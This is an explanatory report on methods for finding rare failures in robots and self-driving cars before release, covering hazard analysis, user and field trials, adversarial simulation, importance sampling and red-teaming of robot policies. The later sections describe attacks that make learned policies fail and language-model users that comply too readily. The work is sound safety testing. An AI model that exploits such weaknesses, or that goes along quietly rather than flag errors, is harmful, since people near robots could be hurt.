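According to the 2024 paper, the rarity of dangerous events matters, and the shape of their distribution, including any "long tail", does not. That is right for training on a single rare event and for the deaths Kalra and Paddock studied. But in the repair example, both robots failed equally often, and how much the engineers could achieve depended on how many kinds of problem caused the failures. A team needs more examples to solve one very rare problem, but if it has 1,000 rare problems, it also needs a way to solve many of them at once.

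### A power law for sudden braking

If rare events followed a simple mathematical curve, engineers might be able to estimate how often they happen from data on more common events. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports such a curve for one aspect of driving. The researchers trained a neural network to predict a vehicle's acceleration a fifth of a second ahead, along with a standard deviation, the predicted typical size of the error. They then measured how far the actual acceleration was from the prediction, in units of that standard deviation.

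The fitted curve gives the chance δ that the difference exceeds a size s as δ = (1 + s/a)^(1/k), where a sets the scale and k, a negative number, determines how quickly large differences become rare. It fits data on human drivers and automated vehicles from several countries with an average R² of about 0.97, where 1 is a perfect fit. A bell curve, the usual assumption, underestimates the chance of differences of more than five standard deviations by a factor of about 71,000 on average.

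That factor may partly reflect a fault in the predictions. Compared with a standard bell curve, it implies that about 4 percent of differences exceeded five standard deviations, which would mean the network's expected errors were much too small.

More persuasively, Chen and colleagues used the curve in a traffic simulator, where simulated human drivers had 3.1 crashes per million miles, compared with about 2 for real drivers. With the bell curve, the simulated drivers had none in 35 million miles.

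This could make simulated traffic more realistic, but we can learn very little from it about novel situations. The curve describes how strongly a vehicle brakes or accelerates compared with a prediction, so its tail consists of extreme values of a familiar quantity. It doesn't represent new kinds of events, such as a man lighting a firework in front of a taxi. Chen and colleagues limit their analysis to acceleration over short horizons. A delivery company can't use a curve fitted to sudden braking to estimate how many kinds of obstacle its robots have yet to meet.

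### Does a robot have to meet each kind?

All the repair calculations are based on the assumption that fixing one of the 1,000 kinds does nothing for the others. In a 2026 interview with Tech Brew, Ed Olson, chief executive of the self-driving vehicle company May Mobility, compares collecting edge cases to playing Pokémon, a game in which players try to catch every creature. He says this way of handling them "doesn't work very well" because there are so many rare cases. A new sixteen-year-old driver has seen very little but can reason about unfamiliar situations. Olson believes that a vehicle with some understanding of how the world works and how people behave would need far less data than one that learns by rote.

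This is a serious objection. Suppose the 1,000 kinds fall into ten families, and a robot that can handle one member of a family can work out the rest. Its developers would then move from the left column of the table to the right one, and the same 5,000 hours of testing would bring a huge improvement instead of a trivial one. Liu and Feng also list better reasoning as one of three possible remedies for rarity, along with better use of rare data and measures to make dangerous events less frequent. They note that people typically learn to drive in less than a hundred hours.

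Koopman agrees that nobody can catch every rare case, and says that companies spent tens of billions of dollars finding this out. But he doubts that machines can do what Olson's teenager does. He writes that machine learning "has no common sense" and imitates it unevenly at best. He thinks robotaxi companies have already conceded this by employing people to advise the cars remotely when something odd happens. He expects acceptable safety without such help to take at least another decade, if it is possible at all.

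The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had made a similar complaint in 2023, just after California allowed two companies to run robotaxis around the clock throughout San Francisco. *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven't Earned Their Stripes* argues that driverless cars depend too much on data and too little on reasoning, so that however much data they get, "there's always something new". In his example, a person who has seen few parades will notice the crowd and wait, but a car that has learned to recognise individual pedestrians may be unable to interpret the scene.

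Marcus and Olson want much the same thing but disagree about whether anyone knows how to build it. The evidence has shifted somewhat towards Olson since 2023. General AI models have become much better at reasoning, and one can now direct a robot through altered tabletop scenes after a few demonstrations. But Olson sells the approach he recommends and gives no figures for how often his vehicles handle a new kind of situation correctly. Companies could collect such figures by recording every first encounter with such a situation, including those that go well. A vehicle that generalises should do nearly as well on first encounters as on repeats.

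His example of the teenager is also weaker than it seems. New drivers crash considerably more often than experienced ones, so reasoning evidently doesn't fully replace experience. The authorities can license her after a short test because they know from millions of earlier drivers roughly how people who pass it will drive. They have no such history for a new reasoning system. It may fail much less often than a system that learned by rote, but if its makers have only test results to support a claim of one failure per million hours, they need about three million hours of testing without a failure.

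## Which tests with people and real places find surprises before release?

No company can run a new robot for three million hours before selling it. But many surprises in homes and public places, such as snoring guests and playing children, were common enough that a short test with the right people in the right place could have found them. Teams usually start with methods that need no robot, because drawings are easy to change.

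### Misuse that designers should expect

ISO 12100, the general machine safety standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), has designers consider *reasonably foreseeable misuse*. This means use the maker did not intend but which predictable human behaviour can cause. For example, if a delivery robot has a flat top at waist height, somebody will put a coffee on it, even if the manual warns against it.

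The current edition of ISO 12100 dates from 2010. A second draft of its revision failed a vote, according to *Revision of EN ISO 12100 ‘Safety of Machinery’ Reaches Critical Stage*, a notice from the European standards bodies CEN-CENELEC. The dispute over "tolerable risk", a concept that EU machinery law does not recognise, continues. DIN's *ISO/DIS 12100* (2026), an entry in the German standards catalogue, lists a new draft from July 2026 that was open for comment until 14 September. Foreseeable misuse still has its own clause under hazard identification, according to ELOT's *prEN ISO 12100*, the revision's entry in the Greek catalogue. The revision of ISO 13482, which covers robots that work close to people, is further along. ISO lists a final draft in the approval phase that will replace the 2014 edition and cover both personal and commercial service robots.

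These standards leave gaps for robots in everyday places. ISO 12100 does not cover damage to pets, property or the environment, as DIN notes, so a vacuum that spreads pet waste across a carpet might still meet the standard. Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments*, point out that most of the relevant standards come from industry and assume healthy working adults who know the risks of their workplace. They also worry about indirect harm in public spaces, where a litter-collecting robot could pick up somebody's medical supplies, or knock over a charcoal grill and scatter the embers.

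The 2022 edition of the standard ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, deals with hazards that arise even when nothing in the vehicle is broken. It sorts situations by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous, and has separate chapters on evaluating known and unknown scenarios. Engineers fix the known hazards and search for unknown ones. A lit firework in the road may have been an unknown hazard for Waymo's cars until the evening of 4 July 2026.

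This division makes clear that solving every known problem leaves the unknown ones untouched, but it doesn't show engineers where to look for them. The boundary around misuse is also unclear. An earlier version, ISO (2019), included foreseeable misuse but excluded "feature abuse", meaning deliberate changes to how the system operates. Taping over a sensor is probably excluded. It is harder to say whether a child holding a hand in front of the sensor for fun is excluded too, but the makers need a plan for that in either case.

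### Guide words and a cup

HAZOP, short for "hazard and operability", is a method for identifying ways a process could go wrong. Process industries such as chemicals have used it since the 1970s. Analysts break a process into parts and combine each part with *guide words* such as "no", "more", "early" and "reverse". In a chemical plant, for example, combining "flow" with "reverse" leads analysts to consider a product running backwards through a pipe. *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016) adapts the method to robots. The analyst draws each task as a sequence of signals and physical contacts between person and robot, then applies the guide words to each signal and contact.

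Suppose a person holds out a used cup to a household robot. The robot closes its gripper and beeps to show that it has a firm hold, and the person lets go. Engineers can raise many questions about this handover with just three guide words.

| Guide word | What might happen | What the designers have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Too early | The person lets go before the gripper has closed, perhaps because a microwave beeped | Is a beep a good signal? What does the robot do about broken china? |
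| Too early | The gripper closes while the person's fingers are still around the cup | How hard may it squeeze? |
| Reversed | The person remembers that there is still coffee in the cup and pulls it back | How does the robot recognise a pull, and does it let go? |
| Reversed | The robot reaches for the cup, and the person thinks it is offering something and takes hold of the gripper | Can a person's grip damage it or pull it over? |
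| By someone else | A toddler holds up the cup from below the camera's view | Does the robot wait, search or drive into the child? |
| By someone else | A guest hands over a cup that another guest is still using | Whose cup may the robot take away? |

An analyst can write such a table in minutes and use some of its rows to plan inexpensive experiments. For example, the designers could have twenty strangers hand cups to a dummy gripper to find out how early people let go.

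In Guiochet's version, the guide words for "by someone else" are "other than", applied to whoever sends or receives a signal. One of his three projects involved a mobile robot with an arm that worked among people in factories and could hand them objects. The analyst skipped all the guide words about senders and receivers for that project because the drawings showed only one robot and one person. The method can vary only what someone has drawn, so the analysis would miss the possibility of a second worker reaching in.

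The method is thorough about what the drawing includes. Guiochet's tables also include the case where a robot reacts to the wrong event. Considering that case for the assistant in the Japanese hotel room would have prompted an analyst to ask what other sounds the microphone might register as speech, and snoring is a fairly obvious answer.

Each of the three guide-word studies took less than half a month of one person's work. For a robotic walker that helps patients stand up and walk, one analyst considered 993 possible deviations in the robot's tasks and exchanges with people, and the project ended up with a list of 16 hazards. The walker's developers had also held a conventional workshop in which a safety analyst and robot experts listed hazards together. The guide words led to every hazard on the workshop's list and to new ones, such as the robot getting in the way of medical staff during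 an emergency.

Guiochet accepts that no single technique finds all hazards. His drawings leave out the conditions around the robot, so the analysis does not distinguish a handover in a bright kitchen from one in a dark bedroom. Deciding which of hundreds of deviations matter also takes skill.

### A checklist from experience

It takes experience to know to consider Wi-Fi or rain. Liang and colleagues tried to put such experience into a checklist. The six authors listed the steps they had taken, or wished they had taken, in their own deployments and merged the lists. The result was hard to read, so they arranged it in a table with three phases (before, during and after the deployment) and three domains (robot, human and public). When the table became unwieldy, they put each of its 48 topics on a virtual card, with the detailed items on the back.

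They then interviewed six experts for an hour each and watched them explore the cards. The experts mostly suggested additions. One objected to the order of the cards, because some researchers choose a robot and then look for a site, while others start with the site.

The card on site visits advises researchers to go at about the time of day the robot will operate, try the Wi-Fi in several spots, and look for places where the robot might struggle, such as gutters and tactile paving. When Sydney Thompson used the checklist for her robot in the university rotunda, it reminded her team to document changes in people's behaviour. The robot's handlers noted that the rotunda filled up on a rainy day because people stood around inside instead of walking through.

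Reading the cards takes an afternoon at most, so this may be the quickest method. But nobody has measured whether teams that use the checklist have fewer failures. The evidence so far is one author's experience and the approval of six experts, one of whom wished they had had it two years earlier. The checklist is also based on problems that a dozen researchers met, mostly in studies where staff were on hand to look after the robot, so a company that leaves its product alone with customers will need other cards.

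### Strangers with a goal

To see what ordinary users do, a team needs testers who differ from the engineers in age and occupation and know nothing about the robot. Ideally, a few of them would prefer not to have it around.

The team gives each person a goal, such as getting a parcel to the third floor, but no instructions, because those would teach people to behave as the designers expect. The team then leaves, and someone watches by video who can stop the robot in an emergency but does not answer questions.

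Workarounds are the most important thing to record on video, because the robot's own log will not show them.

Such trials can be small if the behaviour is common. If a share p of users does something, the chance that at least one of n participants does it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With five participants, the team has a 67 percent chance of seeing something that one user in five does. It needs 29 participants for a 95 percent chance of seeing something that one in ten does. With ten participants, it will probably miss something that only one in a hundred does. The formula assumes that participants are a random sample of future users. If they are all engineers from the laboratory next door, they may all step out of the robot's way, and testing 29 of them would then reveal little more than testing one.

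Watching people also reveals things that asking them does not. Memmesheimer and colleagues tested Pepper, a humanoid robot, in the public library of Duisburg, Germany. Its developers had held focus groups and interviews with local people and concluded that it should recommend books and read from them. But one visitor who talked to it was looking for a specific book. Pepper often misunderstood the visitor and made long pauses. It eventually gave information about the book but not its location. An hour at the library's information desk would probably have shown the developers that many visitors don't need recommendations.

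Most of the effort goes into recruiting participants and watching video. Even trials with strangers can miss problems. Participants know they are in a study and may be more patient than customers, and an hour is too short for them to get tired of the robot. Designers can also ignore what they see, as they apparently did with the companion robot for older people.

### A hidden driver

A team can test a robot with people before the robot works by running a *Wizard of Oz* trial, in which a hidden person controls the robot while participants believe it acts by itself.

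In *What's a Wizard of Oz Prototype?*, Slawsby (2021) interviewed Chris Jones, then iRobot's chief technology officer, who said he always prefers to test early versions with consumers. He said the company "may or may not have taken products that include duct tape into a home". Some early versions only partly work, and others are fake. Sometimes a person in another room drives the machine with a joystick.

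Jones wants his engineers to hear from consumers directly and to answer the hardest questions about a technology first. He mainly wants to know whether people would benefit from the product, and he gives no figures for problems found. But a taped-together prototype is enough to show where people leave their shoes and how they talk to a machine that is in their way.

The weakness of the method is that a person at the joystick will steer around a sleeping dog without thinking about it, so the trial hides a failure that the finished robot might have. A stricter version would show the driver only what the robot's sensors record and allow only the commands that the robot will have. Whenever the driver wanted to do something else, the team would write down why. The team would then have a list of situations that the design doesn't provide for, before anybody had written the software.

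### In a real building

*Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a survey of robot software testing, distinguishes two kinds of field test. In exploratory tests, people look for unexpected behaviour, and in endurance tests, they run the robot for a long time under sustained load. According to the survey, field tests are often improvised. They are expensive and require a complete robot, but they provide insights that laboratories and simulations cannot.

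*Testing Service Robots in the Field* (Ortega, Hochgeschwender and Berger, 2022) describes how Kelo, a small start-up, used both kinds of test over ten months. Its robot disinfects rooms with ultraviolet lamps and has to switch them off when a person comes near. Two or three times a week, developers took the robot out without a formal plan, and one of them tried to find ways to break it. Once a feature was fairly stable, they planned a full week of endurance tests.

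The developers could not test every combination of distance, posture and obstruction because there were far too many, so they sorted distances by whether the sensors would almost certainly detect a person, almost certainly miss one, or might do either. They then focused on the uncertain distances and their boundaries, where they would learn the most from a test.

Ortega and colleagues conclude that the exploratory tests uncovered corner cases that the company's risk analysis could have missed. When something odd happened, the developers made up a new test on the spot, so they ran more variations than their written procedures contained. The team filed 16 formal incident reports in ten months, overwhelmingly about hardware, while its ordinary test reports were mostly about software. Ortega and colleagues do not report how many problems each kind of test revealed.

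The company had built a reporting tool but used it only occasionally because it took too much time, and many of the roughly 1,650 log files have no matching report. If a small company doesn't write down what happened in a field test, the same surprise may cost it money again.

Developers also ran these tests without strangers. Most person-detection tests involved one person who stayed in place, in the same room, in natural light. But a disinfection robot may well work at night, and a cleaner who comes in with a trolley will be moving.

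Memmesheimer and colleagues took three robots from controlled tests to public places between 2023 and 2025. Four to seven experts attended each one-day test.

| Robot | Controlled test | Public test |
|---|---|---|
| Pepper, in a library | Earned 35.7% of the points for a good conversation | Earned 43.2% |
| Litter collector, in a park | Missed seven items in each of two runs, mostly unfamiliar ones such as rubber bands | Missed 7 of 23 items on a lawn with people; collected all 15 on gravel without disturbance |
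| Sweeper, in a station underpass | Removed 10 of 10 coffee spills and 9 of 10 pieces of paper | Picked up paper and broken glass but spread the coffee around |

The litter collector missed items on the lawn mostly because it avoided people and so never reached the ground near them. It was right to avoid them each time, but the lawn stayed dirty where people were sitting or standing, which is probably where most new litter falls. Testing avoidance and litter collection separately would not have shown this. The robot's log didn't show it either. The log listed 219 items as collected on that run, including litter that was there before the test and some rotten leaves that the software had classed as cigarette butts.

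The spread coffee is harder to interpret. The team made one cleaning run at each stage, about seven months apart, and did not keep systematic records of software versions. The floor, the size of the spills or a software update could have caused it. Pepper's scores come from one conversation each, so the apparent improvement is very weak evidence. Tests this small can show that a problem exists but not how common it is.

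A longer trial reveals problems that a short one can miss, such as Thompson's overheated motor and the ruined seals at a Standard Bots customer. Some situations also occur only at certain times of year. A month in a shopping mall will probably include heavy rain and a big sale, but it takes a year to include both snow and newly cleaned glass in spring. These cases are a good argument for long trials, although none of the studies compared what went wrong when the same robot ran at the same site for a day and for a year.

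### Choosing places that differ

Places that are easy to access, such as the company's own offices or employees' homes, share many of the lab's advantages.

*Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues, 2026) compares care homes with private homes, which a developer might regard as one market. Care homes have staff on site, repeated room types and formal procedures, and their corridors are full of walkers, wheelchairs and hoists. Private homes vary much more, have hardly any technical support, and may go a long time between visits from family or carers. The chapter adds that such everyday details often lead people to use robots in ways that developers would not predict from laboratory tests.

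A team could use the same points to choose its sites. One might be a busy care home with hoists in the corridor, and another a cluttered house where the owner lives alone and a daughter visits on Sundays. A third might be a small flat with poor light, a cat and an unreliable connection. The team is likely to find more surprises in three places like these than in three engineers' flats, even with the same total hours of testing.

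When a team knows what to look for, choosing test sites deliberately works better than picking them at random. If one home in five has a steep threshold between rooms, five homes picked at random have a 33 percent chance of including none. A team that asks about thresholds beforehand can make sure to include a home that has one.

But selected sites don't represent the average customer, so the failure rate there is a poor forecast of the rate after release. Engineers also can't select for a feature they have never thought of, as Fauna's engineers had not thought of office carpet, so it is worth having someone outside the team pick at least one site by their own criteria. Differences within a building matter too, as they did for the hospital delivery robot.

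### Tests built from old surprises

Once a team knows about a surprise, it can turn it into a repeatable test. Waymo's *How do we prepare for rare and odd situations on the road?* (2015) describes an early example, from when the company was still Google's self-driving car project. A special team collected strange events from test drives and its members' commutes, made them stranger, and acted them out on a private track. In one test, people came out of a portable toilet at the roadside, sometimes slowly and sometimes by jumping out. The team varied the car's position, distance and speed, and engineers adjusted the software if the car did something unexpected.

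This method lets engineers stage a rare scene instead of waiting for it on the road. Each scene requires a track, actors and a lot of preparation. The team can only stage situations it imagines, and people who set out to invent "rare and diabolical situations" may overlook dull ones, such as a passenger leaving a door open. Waymo did not report how many faults the scenes revealed, so it is hard to judge whether they were worth the effort.

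Dummies make such tests cheaper, and the results are easier to compare because every manufacturer can use the same object. Memmesheimer and colleagues describe a standard for safety sensors in which the test objects are cylinders and cones that represent a person's body or limbs. One of the required coverings reflects only 1.8 percent of the light that falls on it, much like black corduroy trousers, so a sensor that relies on reflected light can easily miss it.

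Some tests need dummy animals as well. After robotic lawnmowers injured hedgehogs, researchers developed dummy hedgehogs to test mowers without harming live ones. A maker who relied only on ISO 12100 had little reason to look for injuries to animals, because the standard is about harm to people.

A dummy has a fixed size and posture, though, and a mower that stops for it may still run over a smaller animal. Manufacturers may also tune their machines to pass the test. Industrial dummies have the same limitation, since testing with a cylinder that stands for an adult's leg doesn't show how a machine will respond to a crawling baby. These tests mainly keep known problems from recurring, and they find new ones only when somebody varies the tests.

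### Which method finds the most?

None of these studies compares the methods by the number of surprises they find per hour or per dollar. Guiochet comes closest by comparing guide words with a workshop, but he does not say how many hours the workshop took. He also does not check either method's list against what happened when patients used the walker. A proper comparison would give the same robot to several teams, each using one method, and check their lists against a year of failures in the field.

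Until someone does this, it makes sense to use the methods roughly in order of cost, starting with the cheapest. A team that spends its first week on guide words and a checklist will avoid wasting a home trial on problems it could have found at a desk. It should still hold the first trial with strangers early, using a hidden driver if necessary, because desk exercises rely on the engineers' beliefs about users, which only a trial can correct.

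Engineers who use two methods separately can also use the overlap between the results to estimate roughly how many kinds of situation both have missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking some and checking how many of the next catch carry a mark. Suppose guide words reveal 20 kinds of situation and home trials reveal 15, with 5 on both lists. The home trials then found a quarter of the kinds on the guide-word list. If they also found a quarter of all the kinds that exist, there are about 60 in total, and about 30 are on neither list.

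The calculation assumes that the methods are independent, which they rarely are. Obvious situations tend to appear on both lists, which makes the estimated total too low. In Guiochet's comparison, an extreme case, the guide-word analysis identified every hazard on the workshop's list, so the formula gives a total of 16 hazards for the walker, with none left to find. But both exercises took place on paper within the same project, and the drawings used for the guide-word analysis left out lighting. Comparing guide words with trials involving strangers would be more informative, especially if the analyst and the people running the trials did not see each other's lists until the end.

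## What can simulation and deliberate attempts to cause failure find?

Trials with strangers take days to arrange and reveal only what the participants happen to do. In a simulator, a team can run thousands of trials overnight and make every one difficult. In *red teaming*, people or programs deliberately look for conditions that make a robot fail. The term comes from the military, where a red team plays the enemy to find weaknesses in a plan.

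### A virtual worker who looks for trouble

Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021), in *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces*, put a simulated worker into models of factory workplaces and had a program search for movements that would get the worker hurt. The search works like this:

1. The researchers decide what may vary. Here the worker has six ways of walking or standing and six postures of the upper body, which makes 36 combined movements.
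2. The program picks eight movements in a row, each lasting a fifth of a second, and simulates them while the robot does its job.
3. It scores how close the worker came to harm. If the robot touches the worker, the score depends on how hard it could hit compared with the safety limit for that part of the body. For a near miss, the score falls with distance, and beyond 1.5 metres it is close to zero.
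4. It uses the scores to choose the next trial. Mostly it returns to movements that scored well and continues from there, but it also tries some new ones.

The program then starts again, up to 320 times. Eight movements with 36 options each allow about 2.8 trillion sequences, so a random search, which ignores the scores, can easily miss one that leads to an accident. A guided search can use near misses to choose what to try next. If leaning over a fence brings the worker's arm close to the robot, the search can try other ways of leaning there.

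Colleagues who had not worked on the method built six test workplaces, each with a deliberate flaw. In one, a pressure mat stops the robot when someone steps on it, but the mat is too narrow, so a worker can walk around it and reach behind the fence. Guided search missed the flaw in 1 of 60 runs and random search in 7 of 60. With so few misses, the difference could partly be luck, but guided search was also faster on average in all six workplaces, by a factor of 1.4 to 2.9.

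The one time guided search missed, it got stuck on a collision too gentle to count. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) describes a remedy. Its program keeps an archive of different scenes and rewards the search only when a scene causes more failures than similar scenes it has already tried. It also prioritizes scenes at the edge of the robot's abilities, since a scene in which the robot always fails may be impossible.

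### Estimating a failure rate from staged failures

Guided search can show that an accident is possible but not how often it will happen, because the search makes dangerous behaviour much more common in the test than in real use. Engineers can correct for this with *importance sampling*, which weights each result by the true probability of its circumstances divided by their probability in the test.

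Suppose one pedestrian in 10,000 suddenly turns back into the path of a delivery robot, and the robot bumps into one in five of them. On average, the robot then bumps into one in 50,000 of the pedestrians it passes. If engineers simulate 1,000 pedestrians at these rates, they have a 98 percent chance of seeing no bump.

They simulate another 1,000 pedestrians and make half of them turn back. The robot bumps into about 100 people. Each bump gets a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002, so the 100 bumps add up to 0.02. Dividing by 1,000 pedestrians gives 0.00002, or one in 50,000, which is the right answer. To get an equally precise estimate from ordinary pedestrians, they would have to simulate about 5.6 million of them.

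The method works because the test probability cancels out. If circumstances x have a true probability P(x) and a test probability q(x), each failure in them counts P(x)/q(x). On average, those circumstances therefore contribute in proportion to q(x) × P(x)/q(x) = P(x), as they would in real life.

This requires q(x) to be above zero for every situation that can occur in reality and cause a failure. If no simulated pedestrian turns back, the estimate will omit the bumps this causes, whatever the weights. The engineers also have to know P(x). If one real pedestrian in 2,000 turns back, perhaps because children enjoy making the robot stop, the true rate is five times the estimate, and running more simulations will not reveal the error.

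Long scenes cause another difficulty, because a scene's weight is the product of the weights of all its decisions. If a test doubles the probability of 20 decisions in a row, the scene's weight is about one in a million. Weights can then vary so much that a handful of runs dominate the average, and Liu and Feng note that this can make importance sampling severely inefficient in complex traffic. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) found that they could avoid much of this variance by leaving most of the traffic natural and making a few vehicles misbehave at a few moments.

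### Traffic trained to cause crashes

The best-known use of this idea is in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023). In the simulator, the cars around the test car drive according to statistics from real traffic. A neural network sets the probability that the most threatening of these cars will do something dangerous at a given moment, such as cutting in.

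The team removed from the training data every time step at which a crash was not a realistic possibility, so that ordinary driving would not obscure the rare crashes. In one comparison, this removed 99.3 percent of the time steps. A network trained on the remaining 0.7 percent learned to cause more crashes, but one trained on all the data did not.

On a simulated two-lane highway, the test car crashed in about one run in 310, compared with one in 6.3 million in natural traffic. After weighting, the estimated crash rate matched the natural one, overall and for each type of crash. To estimate the rate to within 30 percent, the team needed about 91,000 runs of 400 metres each instead of 190 million, a reduction of about 2,100-fold. For trips of 25 kilometres, the reduction was about 940-fold.

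The researchers also drove a real car on two test tracks in Michigan while its software reacted to virtual traffic. They needed 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other. Natural traffic would have required more than 20 million runs on each, a figure they must have calculated rather than measured. Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* reports a 99.99 percent reduction in test miles.

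These savings are relative to simulated natural traffic, not to crashes on public roads. The method reproduces the simulator's crash rate, so it also reproduces any error in how the simulator models drivers. Feng and colleagues mention a standard scheme that describes driving situations in six layers. Their tests concentrate on two, moving objects and road layout, and not on the layers that include weather and temporary changes to the road. Even among moving objects, the simulator has only vehicles, so it cannot produce a man lighting a firework in front of the car.

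*Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* (Qian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) selects test cases from a very large study of everyday driving. The selection is meant to resemble real traffic and still cover dangerous corner cases. The drivers in these cases are real, which removes one source of error, but the selection cannot include anything the study did not record.

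### Simulated people

The virtual factory worker has only 36 movements, and each sequence lasts 1.6 seconds. The worker never drops a tool, gets tired or props a gate open to save time. Huck and colleagues did not compare the movements with those of real workers, and a person has to replay each accident and decide whether it is realistic. These limits matter little for the flaws they planted, because a gap in a fence is dangerous whoever reaches through it, but they matter more for a robot that talks to people or depends on their patience.

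Language models can produce much more varied behaviour. *From Ideal to Real* (2026) uses them to invent the actions of residents in a simulated smart home. Without the language models, the home rarely broke its safety rules, as one would expect of a system designed around those rules, but it broke them more often when the models chose what residents did. This shows that invented actions can lead to violations, though real residents might cause different ones.

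*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with people as users of chat software. In the study, 451 people played customers of an automated airline or shop assistant, together covering 165 tasks such as booking a flight. Then 31 language models played the same customers. On a 0 to 100 scale of similarity to the human participants, the best model scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 against one another. The models were too cooperative. They gave all their details at the start, rarely seemed unsure and quietly changed course when the assistant made a mistake, where people would have objected, so the assistant succeeded more often with the models than with people.

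More capable models were not reliably better at this, and all four models trained specifically to imitate people scored below the best general models. The human participants were paid volunteers playing a part, so real customers with a cancelled flight may be even less cooperative.

An overly polite simulated user does more harm than good if it convinces a robot's makers that the robot is ready. The children who held a robot in place and the museum visitors who walked off mid-tour did not behave like these simulated users. A team could instruct the models to be rude, but the team would then be choosing the behaviour.

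Two studies of other software reach similar conclusions. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) found that language models often behaved in an idealised way. People tend to disclose more when they have explicit control over their data, but some simulated users disclosed less. The paper recommends treating the output as "suggestive — not predictive". *Synthetic Cognitive Walkthrough* (2025) had language models step through mobile apps to test their usability. The models navigated well but did not behave much like people. They could still point designers to possible failures.

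*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Chat assistants trained with its simulated users did better with real people. A program generates many communication styles for these users and keeps those that a trained classifier mistakes for human and that together cover a wide range of real behaviour.

All of these comparisons concern people at a screen. A model trained on text may be even worse at predicting what people physically do around a robot, since people rarely write about actions such as leaving a taxi door open. It can still help with brainstorming, for example by suggesting what might go wrong for each guide word in a hazard analysis.

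### Breaking a learned policy without a robot

A robot's learned policy can fail after changes that its developers would consider trivial. *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (2026) tested several policies on simulated tabletop tasks with a heavier object and an instruction that described it in different words. The success rate fell from 71 to 12 percent for SmolVLA and from 81 to 49 percent for OpenVLA. The new wording caused most of the drop, and the extra weight lowered success by at most 8 more points. Neither change had much effect on two newer policies, so this weakness seems fixable.

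Programs that search for such weaknesses tend to find them. *RedVLA* (2026) reports attack success rates above 90 percent in many of its tests. A high rate shows that the attack works well, but without weighting it doesn't measure how often the same conditions would occur in a household.

Building simulated tabletops that look like a particular robot's surroundings takes months. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) avoid this by editing photographs. They start with pictures from the robot's ordinary work and have an image generator change one thing in each, for example by adding a person beside the table. They then feed the edited pictures to the policy and measure how different each one looks to the policy from its training pictures. If 90 of 100 edited pictures are too unfamiliar, the predicted success rate is 10 percent. The team sets the threshold for "too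 unfamiliar" so that unedited pictures give the robot's known success rate, about 65 percent.

The researchers ran more than 500 trials with a real robot arm to check the predictions for twelve changes. On average, the predictions were off by 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for another. Part of the error is due to chance, since each condition had only about 20 trials. A person standing close to the table made little difference to the first policy, but changing the table's height by a few centimetres cut that policy's success rate from about 65 to about 10 percent. Engineers might have expected the policy to handle the height change, because its training included more than 3,000 demonstrations with objects in varied positions.

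The team also used the predictions to choose where to collect more data. It recorded about an hour of new demonstrations in each of the three conditions with the worst predicted performance. With this data, the robot succeeded two to seven times as often in those conditions, and two to five times as often under light and table colours that the new data did not include.

Majumdar and colleagues point out that the method misses anything a camera cannot detect, such as an object that is heavier than it looks. It would have missed the suction gripper tearing off fresh shipping labels, because new glue looks the same as old glue. The researchers also chose the twelve changes themselves.

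### Do simulated failures happen on real robots?

An edited photograph shows only the start of a task. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind simulate what follows in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025). They adapted the company's video generator, Veo, to generate the video a robot's four cameras would record if the robot made certain movements. The policy responds to the generated video with new movements, Veo generates the result, and the cycle repeats for eight seconds.

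The team compared the results with more than 1,600 trials on real robots, using eight versions of a policy and five tasks. The generated videos ranked the versions accurately but made all of them look less successful than they were. Engineers can therefore use such videos to choose between two policies, but not to predict how often either will fail in a kitchen. The videos also showed why some attempts failed. For example, when told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the robot reached for a banana, a more familiar object.

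The same team then staged dangerous scenes. In one, a person's hand was near a red block, and the robot was told, "Quick, grab the red block!" Its gripper touched the hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop without first removing a pair of scissors. The researchers rebuilt these scenes with real props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe way.

This is direct evidence that failures found in generated video can recur on hardware, but the examples were selected. The paper does not report how many simulated failures did not recur, or how many real failures the simulator missed. Both probably happen, because the generator sometimes makes objects appear from nowhere and simulates contact between small objects poorly. Eight seconds is also too short for small errors to accumulate and get a robot into difficulty.

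### The limits of a search

A search can only explore what its builders let vary. In one of the factory simulations, two robots stood side by side, each with its own safety zone. The program found that a worker could step into one zone, which stops only that robot, and reach across to the other robot. It found this by combining movements already available to it. In the traffic simulator, three cars boxed in the test car and caused a crash that none of them would have caused alone. A search finds unforeseen combinations like these much more readily than unforeseen kinds of situation, whose elements may not be in the simulator.

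A search also needs a definition of failure. If the score for a simulated vacuum cleaner is the area of floor it covers, a run in which it drives through dog feces and spreads them across every room counts as a success.

Even adding familiar kinds of variety to a simulation, such as more homes, can reveal failures. *HomeLoop* (2026), a simulated household for testing assistant robots, tested an AI model called Gemma on 174 combinations of home and task in ten additional homes. Gemma succeeded in 42.0 percent of them, compared with the 60.3 percent predicted from its results on the same tasks in the main house. A simple scripted program had completed all 174 combinations, so the new homes were not unreasonably hard.

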